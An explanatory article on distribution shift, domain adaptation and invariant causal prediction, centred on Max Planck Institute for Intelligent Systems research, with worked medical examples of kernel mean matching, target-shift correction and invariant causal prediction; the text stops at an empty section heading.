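# Distribution shift, domain adaptation and invariant prediction at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems

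## How data can change between training and use

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to fit a predictive model and the data the model is later used on. Domain adaptation means fitting a model to a new setting when some data from that setting, often unlabelled, are available. Invariant prediction means relying only on relationships that stay the same in every setting. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems (MPI-IS) in Tübingen, Germany, have studied these problems since the 2000s, and their results do not all support the same conclusions.

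The standard example comes from hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays, using 158,323 images from three American hospital systems. A network trained at Mount Sinai Hospital had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.802 on held-out Mount Sinai patients and 0.717 on patients of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

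Training on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH raised the score to 0.931 on held-out patients from those hospitals, but the same network scored only 0.815 in Indiana, the third system. Much of the higher score at the two training hospitals had little to do with patients' lungs. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave a score of 0.861. A network could also identify which of the two hospitals an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. When Zech and colleagues resampled the data so that both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, performance did not drop in Indiana. Making the rates differ tenfold improved the score at the training hospitals but not in Indiana.

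Accuracy on held-out data from the first hospital estimates the model's average accuracy over that hospital's patients. A larger held-out set makes this estimate more precise, but it doesn't show how accurate the model will be at the second hospital, where the distribution of patients is different. Inferring that accuracy from the first hospital's data requires an assumption about how the two distributions are related.

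A model's performance can differ between hospitals even after local tuning. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested one commercial model on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, each of which had first tuned it on its own records. The AUC still ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed an alarm threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare needed one of 37.

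### Four kinds of shift

A domain is one source of data with its own probability distribution, such as one hospital. Write X for the features, the inputs a model sees, and Y for the target, the quantity it predicts. The joint distribution of the two factors in either order:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

Both factorizations hold in every domain. They become useful when one factor changes between domains and the other stays the same. The usual names for shifts depend on which factor changes.

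- **Covariate shift:** P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. The second hospital has older patients, but patients with the same age and findings carry the same risk.
- **Target shift**, also called label shift: P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. The disease is rarer at the second hospital and looks the same when it occurs.
- **Conditional shift:** P(X|Y) changes while P(Y) stays the same. The second hospital has a different scanner.
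- **Generalized target shift:** P(Y) and P(X|Y) both change.

The last three definitions come from *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013), which also proposed corrections for each.

A shift that leaves the conditional distribution unchanged in one factorization can change it greatly in the other. Suppose a certain shadow appears on 80% of X-rays with pneumonia and 10% of X-rays without it, at both hospitals. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the shadow has an 81% chance of having pneumonia at the first hospital, where the pneumonia rate is 34.2%, and a 9% chance at the second, where the rate is 1.2%. P(X|Y) is the same at both hospitals, but a model that learned P(Y|X) at the first overstates the risk for patients with the shadow ninefold at the second.

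Target shift alone cannot explain the pneumonia study's results, however. The AUC of a fixed model compares sick patients with healthy ones, so it depends only on P(X|Y), and a change in prevalence alone would not affect it. Since the AUC fell from 0.802 to 0.717, either the images of sick or healthy patients differed between the hospitals, or the labels did (different text-reading programs produced the two sets of labels). Mixed cases like this one seem to be normal. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) judge that shifts in several components at once are more common than not in healthcare.

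### Why every method needs an assumption

If the change can be arbitrary, no method works. Suppose an analyst wants to predict a yes-or-no diagnosis and has labelled records from the first hospital and unlimited unlabelled records from the second. Two versions of the second hospital could have identical patient features but opposite diagnoses. The analyst's data would be the same in both versions, so any method would return the same predictor. If that predictor is right for a fraction *a* of patients in one version, it is right for 1 − *a* in the other, so its average accuracy across the two is one half.

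Milder, more realistic differences than opposite diagnoses cause the same problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) considers a region of the feature space for which the source data carry no information, such as patients over ninety at a hospital that never admitted any. Two target problems can agree on everything the source contains and disagree in that region, so no learner restricted to the source can guarantee low error on both. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied reweighting, which gives training examples unequal weight so that the sample resembles the new domain. They found pairs of tasks that no one can distinguish using the training inputs, where reweighting greatly improves learning in one task and badly harms it in the other.

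Covariate shift alone does not guarantee that a learner can adapt to a new domain. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents a theorem in which the learner's error exceeds one half with high probability, even though covariate shift holds and the two feature distributions are close. A standard bound on the error in a new domain has three terms: the error in the old domain, a distance between the two feature distributions, and a term for how well any single classifier could perform in both domains. Unlabelled data help to estimate the distance, but computing the last term requires labels from the new domain.

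In practice, someone must then choose an assumption they can defend for the given problem. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018) accept that an assumption about an unseen domain cannot be tested on the training data, and believe that only trivial conclusions follow without one. They choose their assumption on causal grounds.

### Causal models and interventions

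A structural causal model has one equation per variable. Each equation computes its variable from that variable's direct causes, known as its causal parents, and from a noise term, and the noise terms are independent of one another. Butler and colleagues use an example from cancer screening, which reduces to three variables in a row:

smoking → lung cancer → weight loss

- S = N₁ (smoking)
- C = f(S, N₂) (lung cancer)
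- W = g(C, N₃) (weight loss)

Suppose the target is lung cancer. In this example, smoking is its only causal parent, and weight loss is an anticausal feature, meaning an effect of the target. Both help predict lung cancer.

An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. A campaign against smoking replaces the first equation. Fewer people get cancer, but P(C|S), the risk for a smoker or a non-smoker, stays the same. A wider screening programme changes the third equation, because doctors find tumours earlier, when patients have lost less weight. This changes P(W|C), so a rule that infers cancer from weight loss, alone or combined with smoking, no longer holds. A rule that uses smoking alone still holds, but it would also fail if a new carcinogen in the water supply changed f.

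Rojas-Carulla and colleagues make the general point that if domains differ only by interventions on variables other than the target, the distribution of the target given its causal parents is the same in all of them. An intervention on the target itself can change that distribution.

Finding the causal direction is a separate problem. With only two variables, there is no conditional independence to test, so the data fit either direction unless one restricts the equations. One restriction is additive noise, E = φ(C) + N, where C is the cause, E is the effect and N is noise independent of C. Apart from exceptions such as a linear φ with Gaussian noise, a joint distribution fits this form in at most one direction. In practice, people often rely on background knowledge to determine the direction.

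### Causal and anticausal learning

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) examined what the causal direction between two variables implies for machine learning. They assumed that the mechanism P(E|C), which produces the effect E from the cause C, contains no information about the distribution of the cause, P(C), and vice versa. If one changes, there is no reason to expect the other to change too. Their intuition is that a mechanism of nature does not depend on its input. For example, the machinery that splices genetic transcripts may work alike in several species whose genomes have different statistics. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) calls the general form of this assumption the principle of independent causal mechanisms.

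The assumption picks out a different stable factor for each direction of prediction.

When X causes Y, P(Y|X) describes the mechanism that produces Y. A change in P(X) gives no reason to expect this mechanism to change, so the natural assumption is covariate shift, in which P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same. The fitted model may still need adjusting, because learning from limited data tends to produce a simple function that fits well where the training inputs were dense, and the new inputs may lie elsewhere.

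When Y causes X, the mechanism is P(X|Y), and target shift is the natural expectation. Handwritten digits are the paper's example: a person intends to write a 7, and the intention produces the image. In 2015 Zhang, Gong and Schölkopf, in *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, put clinical diagnosis in the same class. Here P(Y|X), the thing a classifier learns, is a by-product of both P(Y) and P(X|Y), and it moves whenever either does. If only P(Y) has changed, to P′(Y), Bayes' rule repairs the classifier:

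P′(Y|X) = P(X|Y) P′(Y) / P′(X)

Independence means that the two factors change separately. The mechanism P(X|Y) can still change, and a new scanner is enough to change it.

Schölkopf and colleagues used the same reasoning to predict when semi-supervised learning helps. This method adds unlabelled examples from the same domain to a labelled training set, and the extra values of X improve the estimate of P(X). If X causes Y, P(X) contains no information about P(Y|X), so the extra examples should be useless. If Y causes X, the two distributions are generally dependent, so they may help.

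A simple example shows the asymmetry exactly. Suppose Y is uniform between 0 and 1, and X = f(Y) for an unknown increasing function f. Predicting Y from X means learning f⁻¹. Because Y is uniform, P(X ≤ x) = P(Y ≤ f⁻¹(x)) = f⁻¹(x). Anyone who knows that Y is uniform can therefore estimate f⁻¹(x) from the share of unlabelled X values below x, without any labelled pairs. If the causal direction is reversed, so that X is uniform and Y = f(X), more values of X show only that X is uniform, which is compatible with every f.

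Janzing and Schölkopf (2015), in *Semi-Supervised Interpolation in an Anticausal Learning Scenario*, proved a result of this kind for increasing functions. They wrote independence as an orthogonality condition and showed that unlabelled data help if and only if the condition fails, which they expect only when Y is the cause. A related formula in *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) gives some feel for what independence demands. For an increasing function f from cause to effect on the unit interval, it requires

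∫ log f′(c) p(c) dc = ∫ log f′(c) dc

In words, f is not systematically steeper where causes are common. When the inverse function and the distribution of the effect are used instead, the left side exceeds the right unless f is the identity. *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* (2025) stresses that all such results depend on the independence assumption.

### The evidence for the prediction

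Schölkopf and colleagues used results from three earlier studies rather than running new experiments, and sorted the datasets by causal direction. They counted a dataset as anticausal or confounded if at least one feature was an effect of the target or shared a hidden cause with it.

The first study compared 11 semi-supervised methods with ordinary classifiers on eight benchmark datasets. Unlabelled data brought no significant gain on the only causal dataset but helped on most of the anticausal or confounded ones. The second study tested self-training, in which a classifier labels new examples and then learns from them, using six base classifiers and 26 datasets. Self-training did not significantly reduce errors on the three causal datasets but helped on several of the others.

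The regression results are the clearest. Before the analysis, the researchers classed seven of the 31 datasets as anticausal and nine as causal. Unlabelled data lowered the error on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.0156) and made little difference on most of the causal ones (p = 0.6523).

This evidence is suggestive but thin. The p-value of 0.0156 is the lowest that a two-sided version of the test can produce with seven datasets, but seven is a small sample. The high p-value on nine other datasets does not show that the effect there is zero. The sorting of datasets was also subjective, as the paper admits, and it yielded only four causal classification datasets. Later overviews such as *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) describe the prediction as corroborated, although the original paper called its meta-analysis "preliminary". *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin,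 von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) made a broader check in language processing. It reviewed more than 100 published studies of semi-supervised learning and 30 of domain adaptation, and found the results consistent with the causal account.

### The same shift from different origins

Knowing which factor changed is not enough to decide how to respond. Butler and colleagues point out that a change in P(Y|X) can come from a changed mechanism, a shifted hidden confounder or selection. All three can produce the same statistical pattern, but each needs a different remedy.

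In the fictional opening example, a hospital's sepsis model fails at a second hospital. Because the input distributions differ, the engineers try reweighting, but it helps little. The second hospital uses different monitoring equipment, so the same patient produces different readings there, and calibrating the measurements solves the problem. If the disease or its treatment had changed instead, the usual remedy would be to collect new labelled cases.

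A hidden confounder U is an unrecorded variable that influences both X and Y, for instance poverty. The risk that a model learns is an average over it:

P(Y|X) = Σᵤ P(Y|X,u) P(u|X)

If the second hospital serves a poorer district, P(U) changes, and P(X), P(Y) and P(Y|X) can all change with it, even though every mechanism stays the same. More data from the first hospital will not help, because correcting for the change requires measuring U or a proxy for it.

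Selection determines who enters the records. If doctors order a test mainly for patients they already suspect of being ill, for reasons not in the records, then P(Y|X) among tested patients differs from P(Y|X) among all patients. Correcting for this requires modelling how patients came to be tested and weighting the records accordingly.

### The people and the three views

Most of the work comes from the institute's Empirical Inference department, where Bernhard Schölkopf is a director. Invariant prediction grew out of a collaboration with ETH Zurich, and its founding paper is *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2016). The main challenge to it comes from the same institute, where Moritz Hardt and his doctoral student Vivian Nastl tested causal predictors against ordinary ones. Hardt, previously at the University of California, Berkeley, joined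 in July 2021 and founded the Social Foundations of Computation department, according to idw's *Social perspective on computer science at the center of research*. Nastl's other advisers are Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen, two of the founders of invariant prediction (Nastl's institute page).

One view is that unlabelled data from the new domain can correct for a shift if one knows which factor changed and the change is simple enough. The causal view is that a model meant for unseen domains should use only the features whose relationship to the target stays the same. Nastl and Hardt's results support the simpler policy of training on every available feature, because the extra information helps more in practice than the stability does.

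## The case for correcting the shift with unlabelled data

A hospital that adopts a model built elsewhere often has many records of its own patients but few confirmed diagnoses. The records alone show how P(X) at the hospital differs from P(X) in the training data. If the engineers also know which factor of the joint distribution changed, they can often use P(X) to work out how that factor changed, alter the training data to match and retrain the model. The Tübingen researchers used the kernel mean embedding in their versions of this method, which can also be used to detect a shift.

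### Detecting a shift

Two distributions can have the same average and differ in spread, or have the same average and spread and differ in shape. The kernel mean embedding compares all such properties at once. It starts from a kernel k(x, t), a measure of similarity between two data points. The Gaussian kernel, for instance, equals 1 when the points are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The embedding of a distribution P is the function

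μ_P(t) = E[k(X, t)], with X drawn from P

The kernel mean embedding of P, evaluated at a point t, gives the average similarity between t and a random draw from P. With a Gaussian kernel, this amounts to a smoothed version of the distribution.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance between two embeddings. If x and x′ are independent draws from P, and z and z′ are independent draws from Q, then

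MMD²(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(x, z)]

The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the sum of the average similarities within each distribution, minus twice the average similarity between them. Averaging over pairs of data points gives an estimate of each term. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Some other kernels miss certain differences, and a polynomial kernel of degree two, for example, cannot distinguish distributions with the same mean and variance.

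In the simplest case, each patient either has or lacks a single symptom, and the kernel is 1 if two patients agree on it and 0 otherwise. If 45% of training patients and 24% of new patients have the symptom, MMD² = (0.45 − 0.24)² + (0.55 − 0.76)² = 0.088.

Estimates from finite samples are rarely exactly zero, so a test needs a threshold. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) proposes several tests, including one whose threshold is valid for any pair of distributions. With a Gaussian kernel, 1,000 points from each distribution and a false-alarm rate of 5%, that threshold is an MMD of about 0.15, which is cautious and misses small differences. A more sensitive test estimates how the statistic would vary if the two distributions were the same, for instance by resampling from the merged samples. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Chatterjee and Ramdas, 2025)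 avoids this slow resampling with a variant that loses only a little power. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a monitor that uses the MMD to continuously compare a classifier's most recent internal representations with a stored reference set.

No test is guaranteed to find every difference between two distributions with a fixed amount of data. Gretton and colleagues prove this by drawing m² points from a distribution P and letting Q be the distribution that picks one of those points at random. P and Q may be very different, but m draws from Q have more than a 60% chance of containing no repeats, and in that case they are a sample from P.

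A more serious limitation for prediction is that the test compares only features, so it can detect a change in P(X) but can't show whether P(Y|X) changed. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters for tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on synthetic tables that can predict on a new table without further training. It compared label-free alarms on 14 shifts, with 128 examples per batch. The MMD alarm went off in 68% to 100% of trials on the seven shifts that lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, but it also went off in virtually every trial on five of the seven harmless shifts. Accuracy rose by 9.4 points after one of those five shifts.

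The reverse error is worse. Nguyen and colleagues also swapped the labels of the test examples without changing the features. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points, but on nine of ten datasets their detector performed about the same as it did with no shift. No detector without labels could do better, because the features had not changed.

Checking P(Y|X) directly requires labels from both domains. Moskvichev, Chau and Sejdinovic (2026), in *Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings*, describe several kernel distances for this purpose. One embeds each domain's distribution of Y at each value of X, then averages the distance between the two embeddings over X. Moskvichev and colleagues assume that the same feature values can occur in both domains. When this assumption fails, the existing measure of the change in P(Y|X) is not well defined, according to *General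 Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026).

### Kernel mean matching for covariate shift

Without labels from the new domain, then, one has to assume something about P(Y|X). Covariate shift, the natural assumption when the features cause the target, is that it has not changed. In that case the expected loss in the new domain, written with a prime, is a weighted loss in the old one:

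E′[loss(X, Y)] = E[β(X) loss(X, Y)], where β(x) = P′(x) / P(x)

If patients of a certain kind are four times as common at the new hospital, each such patient in the training data should count four times.

One could estimate P and P′ separately and divide. But where P(x) is small, a small error in estimating it can produce an enormous weight. In 2007 Huang, Smola and colleagues, in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, found the weights without estimating either distribution. Their method, kernel mean matching, takes m training points xᵢ and n unlabelled points x′ⱼ from the new domain, and solves

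minimize over β: ‖ (1/m) Σᵢ βᵢ k(xᵢ, ·) − (1/n) Σⱼ k(x′ⱼ, ·) ‖²

subject to 0 ≤ βᵢ ≤ B and |(1/m) Σᵢ βᵢ − 1| ≤ ε

The quantity to minimize is the squared MMD between the reweighted training sample and the new sample. Up to a constant, it expands to

(1/m²) Σᵢ Σₗ βᵢ βₗ k(xᵢ, xₗ) − (2/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ βᵢ k(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)

The first term penalizes weight on training points that already have many close neighbours in the training set, and the second rewards weight on training points that resemble many new points. The problem is a quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently. The limit B stops a few examples from dominating, and ε allows the average weight to differ slightly from 1.

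The method needs overlapping support: any feature values that occur in the new domain must also be possible in the training domain.

Overlap between the training and test distributions doesn't help much if training examples are rare where test examples are common. Huang and colleagues prove that, even with the correct weights, the bound on the distance between the two sample embeddings is proportional to √(B²/m + 1/n), where B is the largest weight allowed, m is the number of training examples and n is the number of test examples. If B is 10, then 10,000 training examples count for only as much in this bound as 100 examples with weights of at most 1, so very different domains need very large training sets.

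In a first experiment, the researchers fitted a straight line to points from a cubic curve, with training inputs centred on 0.5 and test inputs centred on 0. An ordinary fit predicted the test data very badly. Over 100 trials, kernel mean matching beat both another published reweighting method and, surprisingly, weighting by the true density ratio.

They then selected training examples from existing datasets in a biased way. On a breast cancer dataset of 699 cases, they over-sampled cases with high values of one feature, repeating this for each of the nine features. Kernel mean matching consistently had lower error than no weighting, and did at least as well as weights from the true selection probabilities. Across 23 further experiments, it always improved on no weighting and was the most accurate method in 13. It helped even in the experiments where selection depended on the label, which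 violates the covariate shift assumption.

These results are encouraging, but the researchers created the shifts by sampling from one dataset, so the overlap the method needs was largely built in. Gains also depend on the model. Gretton, Smola and colleagues (2009) found them greatest and most consistent when the fitted model is simpler than the data suggest, such as a straight line fitted to a cubic curve. The line cannot fit the whole curve, so the weights determine which part it fits. Weighting helps less when the model is flexible enough to learn P(Y|X) everywhere.

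### Target shift, and a worked example

A disease causes its symptoms, so diagnosis calls for a different assumption. Kun Zhang, Schölkopf, Muandet and Wang treated this case in *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift*. Suppose that Y causes X and that only P(Y) has changed. Let β(y) = P′(y) / P(y). Then

P′(X) = Σ_y P(X|y) P′(y) = Σ_y β(y) P(y) P(X|y)

The labelled training data give P(y) and P(X|y), and the unlabelled data give P′(X). Only β is unknown, so one looks for the β that makes the two sides agree. The paper does this with kernel embeddings, including an embedding of the conditional distribution P(X|Y). Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components*, later showed that a simpler objective suffices:

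minimize over β: ‖ (1/m) Σᵢ β(yᵢ) k(xᵢ, ·) − (1/n) Σⱼ k(x′ⱼ, ·) ‖²

This is almost the same problem as kernel mean matching, except that the weight now depends on the diagnosis, so all patients with the same diagnosis get the same weight.

Suppose a symptom occurs in 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, and half of the training patients are sick. At a new hospital, 24% of patients show the symptom. If q is the share of sick patients there,

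0.8 q + 0.1 (1 − q) = 0.24, so q = 0.2

The weights are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for sick patients and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for healthy ones. Without using any confirmed diagnoses from the new hospital, the correction lowers the probability that a patient with the symptom is sick from 0.40/0.45 = 0.89 to 0.16/0.24 = 0.67.

With the same 24%, kernel mean matching would give patients with the symptom a weight of 0.24/0.45 = 0.53 and the others 0.76/0.55 = 1.38. It would leave the risk given the symptom at 0.89 and imply that 35% of the new patients are sick. Both sets of weights reproduce the new P(X) exactly, so the unlabelled data cannot show whether 20% or 35% is right. The choice depends entirely on the assumption about which factor changed.

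A wrong assumption can also go unnoticed. Suppose 20% of the new patients are sick, but the symptom now occurs in only 50% of the sick, perhaps because they arrive at an earlier stage of the disease. Then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 18% of patients have the symptom. The method solves 0.8 q + 0.1 (1 − q) = 0.18 and estimates that 11% are sick.

| | Truth | Corrected model | Uncorrected model |
|---|---|---|---|
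| Share of patients who are sick | 20% | 11% | 50% |
| Risk with the symptom | 56% | 51% | 89% |
| Risk without the symptom | 12% | 3% | 18% |

The correction still improves the estimate for patients with the symptom. For patients without it, the correction makes the estimate worse. It understates their risk, which is dangerous because a doctor might send home a patient whose risk is four times the estimate.

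A second symptom could expose the mistake. Suppose 60% of the sick and 20% of the healthy have it at both hospitals. At the new hospital 28% of patients would have it, which implies that 20% are sick and contradicts the 11% from the first symptom. With many features, there may be no β that reproduces P′(X), and the MMD that remains after reweighting is then a warning that target shift does not hold. A remaining MMD of zero is weaker evidence that it does hold, because several changes together can imitate target shift.

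### When the weights are identifiable

Even if only P(Y) changed, recovering the new P(Y) requires two conditions. First, every value of Y in the new domain must also occur in the training data, because reweighting cannot create examples of a disease that is absent from the first hospital's data. Second, exactly one distribution of Y must reproduce P′(X). When Y is a class label, this holds if the class distributions P(X|Y = c) are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted combination of the others.

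With two classes, linear independence means that the sick and the healthy differ in their features. In practice they must differ enough that small measurement errors don't distort the estimate. In the symptom example, the denominator is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so an error of one percentage point in the symptom rate shifts the estimated share of sick patients by 1.4 points. If the symptom occurred in 15% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, the same error would shift it by 20 points. Nguyen and colleagues had a similar problem when detecting shift. When they changed only the class proportions, their detector did well on seven of ten datasets but missed the change in the bank marketing and diabetes data, where the classes have such similar features that P(X) hardly changed.

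### Location-scale transformations

A new scanner or laboratory device changes P(X|Y), and class weights cannot repair that. The 2013 method handles it by restricting the form of the change. Within each class, every feature may only shift and stretch:

X_new = a(Y) X + b(Y)

Here a(Y) is the scale and b(Y) is the location, with separate values for each feature and class. The method searches for the a and b (and β, if P(Y) may have changed too) that make the transformed training data match the new P(X). It then trains an ordinary model on the transformed, reweighted data.

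This needs richer features than a single symptom, because the symptom rate is one number and cannot determine both the share of sick patients and the symptom's new frequency among them. A continuous measurement gives a whole curve. Suppose its values form a bell curve around 0 for healthy patients and another around 4 for sick ones, and the new hospital's values have peaks at 1 and 5. A device that reads one unit too high would explain both peaks.

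The unlabelled data would look the same if healthy patients now centred on 5 and sick ones on 1. If the curves have the same width and the groups are equally large, this explanation and a device that reads too high both fit perfectly, but they lead to opposite diagnoses. Identifiability therefore needs a further condition, roughly that changes in one class cannot imitate or cancel changes in another. Gong and colleagues also penalize large transformations, which favours the explanation that the device reads too high.

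In *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift*, the researchers report that their corrections were effective on synthetic and real-world datasets.

### Keeping only the components that transfer

The 2013 method assumes that every feature changes by a shift and a stretch, but some features are too noisy for this or change in more complicated ways. Gong and colleagues therefore replace X with a smaller number of linear combinations, WᵀX, that transfer between domains. They choose W together with the class weights so that the reweighted training components match those from the new domain. One version requires P(WᵀX|Y) to be the same in both domains, and another allows a shift and stretch within each class. An optional term favours components that keep the information about Y.

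Earlier methods also searched for stable components, but required P(WᵀX) itself to stay the same. This can select the wrong feature when P(Y) changes. In a small example by Gong and colleagues, the share of one class rises from 50% to 80%. Feature X₁ has the same distribution within each class in both domains, whereas X₂ changes in one class. Without class weights, the squared MMD is 0.077 for X₁ and 0.024 for X₂, so the unstable feature looks better. With class weights, it is 0.0002 for X₁ and 0.064 for X₂, so X₁ correctly looks more stable. In simulations where P(Y) barely changed, however, the older approach did slightly better, because estimating weights adds random error.

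On nine object-recognition tasks, such as training on Amazon product photos and testing on webcam images, the new method was 5 to 24 percentage points more accurate than an uncorrected classifier. It also beat the 2013 method on all nine. On two of the tasks, the 2013 method was less accurate than the uncorrected classifier (49.0% against 54.1% in the worse case), so transforming every feature can reduce accuracy.

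Another test located a device in a building from WiFi signals. When the training and test signals came from different devices, the share of predictions within three metres of the true position in three hallways rose from 60%, 49% and 48% to 87%, 88% and 82%. The 2013 method reached 84%, 77% and 81%. Gong and colleagues credit most of the gain on both benchmarks to the location-scale step, because class proportions changed little. In the WiFi test they also tuned the method's settings on a very small subset of the test domain. A hospital without local diagnoses could hardly do that, so these results may somewhat overstate how well the method works without labels from the test domain.

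### How matching can reverse the labels

Matching P(X) can fail even when the match is perfect. Suppose half of the patients are sick in both domains. A feature is present in 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy in the training data, and these rates are reversed in the new domain. Half of all patients have the feature in each domain, so the MMD is zero and the method corrects nothing. A rule that diagnoses patients as sick if they have the feature and healthy otherwise is right for 80% of the training patients but only 20% of the new ones. Adding a term that favours informative components makes this worse, because the term measures information on the training data and would favour this feature over a weaker but stable one.

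The split between sick and healthy need not be even. If only 20% of the new patients were sick, the reversed feature would be present in 68% of them. Class weights would match that figure exactly by setting the share of sick patients to 80%.

Gong and colleagues' theory covers this failure. They bound the distance between the full distributions of features and labels in terms of J, the remaining squared MMD between the feature distributions. The bound depends on the angle θ between the changes in the two classes. If θ is at most 90 degrees, the distance is at most J. Above 90 degrees, the bound is 2J/sin²θ, which is about 66J at 170 degrees. At 180 degrees, the changes can cancel exactly, as in the half-sick example, and there is no bound.

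They argue that such cancellation is rare when Y causes X, because the distributions of the two classes would have to change in a coordinated way. That seems reasonable for most biological changes but less convincing for changes in record-keeping. If the new hospital codes a normal test result as 1 and the old one coded it as 0, a single change reverses the feature for both sick and healthy patients. A few confirmed diagnoses from the new hospital would reveal the problem, but these methods are designed to work without any.

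## The case for predicting only from relationships that stay the same

Correcting for a shift requires patient records from the new hospital. A company that trains one model for many hospitals doesn't have those records yet, but it may have data from several other hospitals. On the causal view, the model should use only features whose relationship to the target was the same at all of those hospitals, because the other relationships have already proved unreliable.

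A linear example shows the cost and the benefit of this policy. Let X be a patient's exposure to a cause of some disease, Y the severity of the disease, and Z a blood marker that responds to it:

- Y = X + ε
- Z = gY + η

X, ε and η are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The number g is the strength of the marker's response and depends on the hospital's laboratory.

At a hospital where g = 1, the best predictor from both features is (X + Z)/2, with a mean squared error of 0.5. The best predictor from the cause alone is X, with an error of 1, so ignoring the marker doubles the error at this hospital.

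At a hospital with a different g, the predictor X still has an error of 1, because g affects neither X nor Y. The all-feature predictor misses by

Y − (X + Z)/2 = [(1 − g)X + (2 − g)ε − η] / 2

so its mean squared error is

((1 − g)² + (2 − g)² + 1) / 4

The error is 1.5 at g = 0, where the marker is pure noise, and 3.5 at g = −1, where the marker falls as the disease gets worse. But for any g between about 0.38 and 2.62 it is below 1, the error without the marker, and at g = 1.5 it is 0.375, lower than at the training hospital. If g varies around 1 with variance s² among new hospitals, the average error is 0.5 + s²/2, so using the marker is better on average unless s² exceeds 1. A developer who knows nothing about g can't calculate this average, and the error with the marker has no upper limit.

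### Invariant causal prediction

In practice the developer may not know which features are causes, like X, and which are effects, like Z. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016), in *Causal inference by using invariant prediction*, proposed a way to find causes by comparing domains. Their method, invariant causal prediction, searches for sets of features that, like the causal parents, give the target the same conditional distribution in every domain. A fast version works as follows:

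1. Choose a subset of the features, starting with the empty set, and fit one linear regression of Y on that subset to the merged data of all domains.
2. Compute the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted values of Y. Test whether their mean and variance are the same in each domain as in the others.
3. Reject the subset if the residuals differ significantly at a chosen level α, such as 5%.
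4. Repeat this for every subset, and output only the features that belong to all the subsets not rejected.

Suppose the training data come from two equally large hospitals, one with g = 1 and one with g = 2. With unlimited data, the residual variances would be:

| Features used | Hospital with g = 1 | Hospital with g = 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | kept |
| X | 1 | 1 | kept |
| Z | 0.75 | 0.25 | rejected |
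| X and Z | 0.56 | 0.24 | rejected |

The empty set and {X} have no feature in common, so the method outputs nothing. Exposure has the same distribution at both hospitals, so severity does too, and there is no difference for X to explain. If exposure varied more at the second hospital, the test would reject the empty set and the method would output X.

### The guarantee and what it assumes

The main theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − α, the output contains only causal parents of the target. The set of all causal parents is one of the subsets tested, and because it is invariant, a valid test rejects it with probability at most α. If the test doesn't reject it, the intersection can't contain anything outside it. Mistakes about the other subsets can only make the output smaller.

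The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- No domain intervenes on the target itself. The equation that produces Y, including the distribution of its noise, must be the same everywhere.
- No hidden variable influences both the target and its observed parents. (An extension of the method relaxes this.)
- The regression model has the right form, for instance linear, and the test is valid.
- The division of the data into domains does not depend on the target or its effects.

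The analyst does not need to know which variables the interventions changed. This is useful for hospitals, which differ in many ways that nobody has recorded.

The first assumption is the most important, and it fails if the second hospital treats the disease differently. The test then usually rejects every subset, and the method finds nothing. In the discussion printed with the paper, Zhao, Zheng, Hastie and Tibshirani reported a similar result for 11 signalling proteins. The method rejected every model for nine proteins. For the other two, it made three discoveries, only one of which matched a known interaction. They suspected that the linear model was too restrictive. Peters and colleagues replied that some experiments may have intervened on the target protein, and that comparing the experiments two at a time gave more reasonable results.

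Selection can cause a worse error. If patients enter the records because of both X and Y, the method may wrongly identify X as a cause. Several discussants pointed this out, and Peters and colleagues agreed.

The theorem limits false discoveries but doesn't guarantee any true ones. In simulations with 100 settings, the method kept its error rate to about 5%, whereas every competing method reached 40% or more in at least one setting. It was best at recovering the exact set of parents in 23 settings, while a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise was best in 54. More varied domains make the parents easier to identify. In linear Gaussian models, a separate intervention on each feature is enough to identify all the parents if each intervention changes its feature's mean or variance.

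### Results on genes and education

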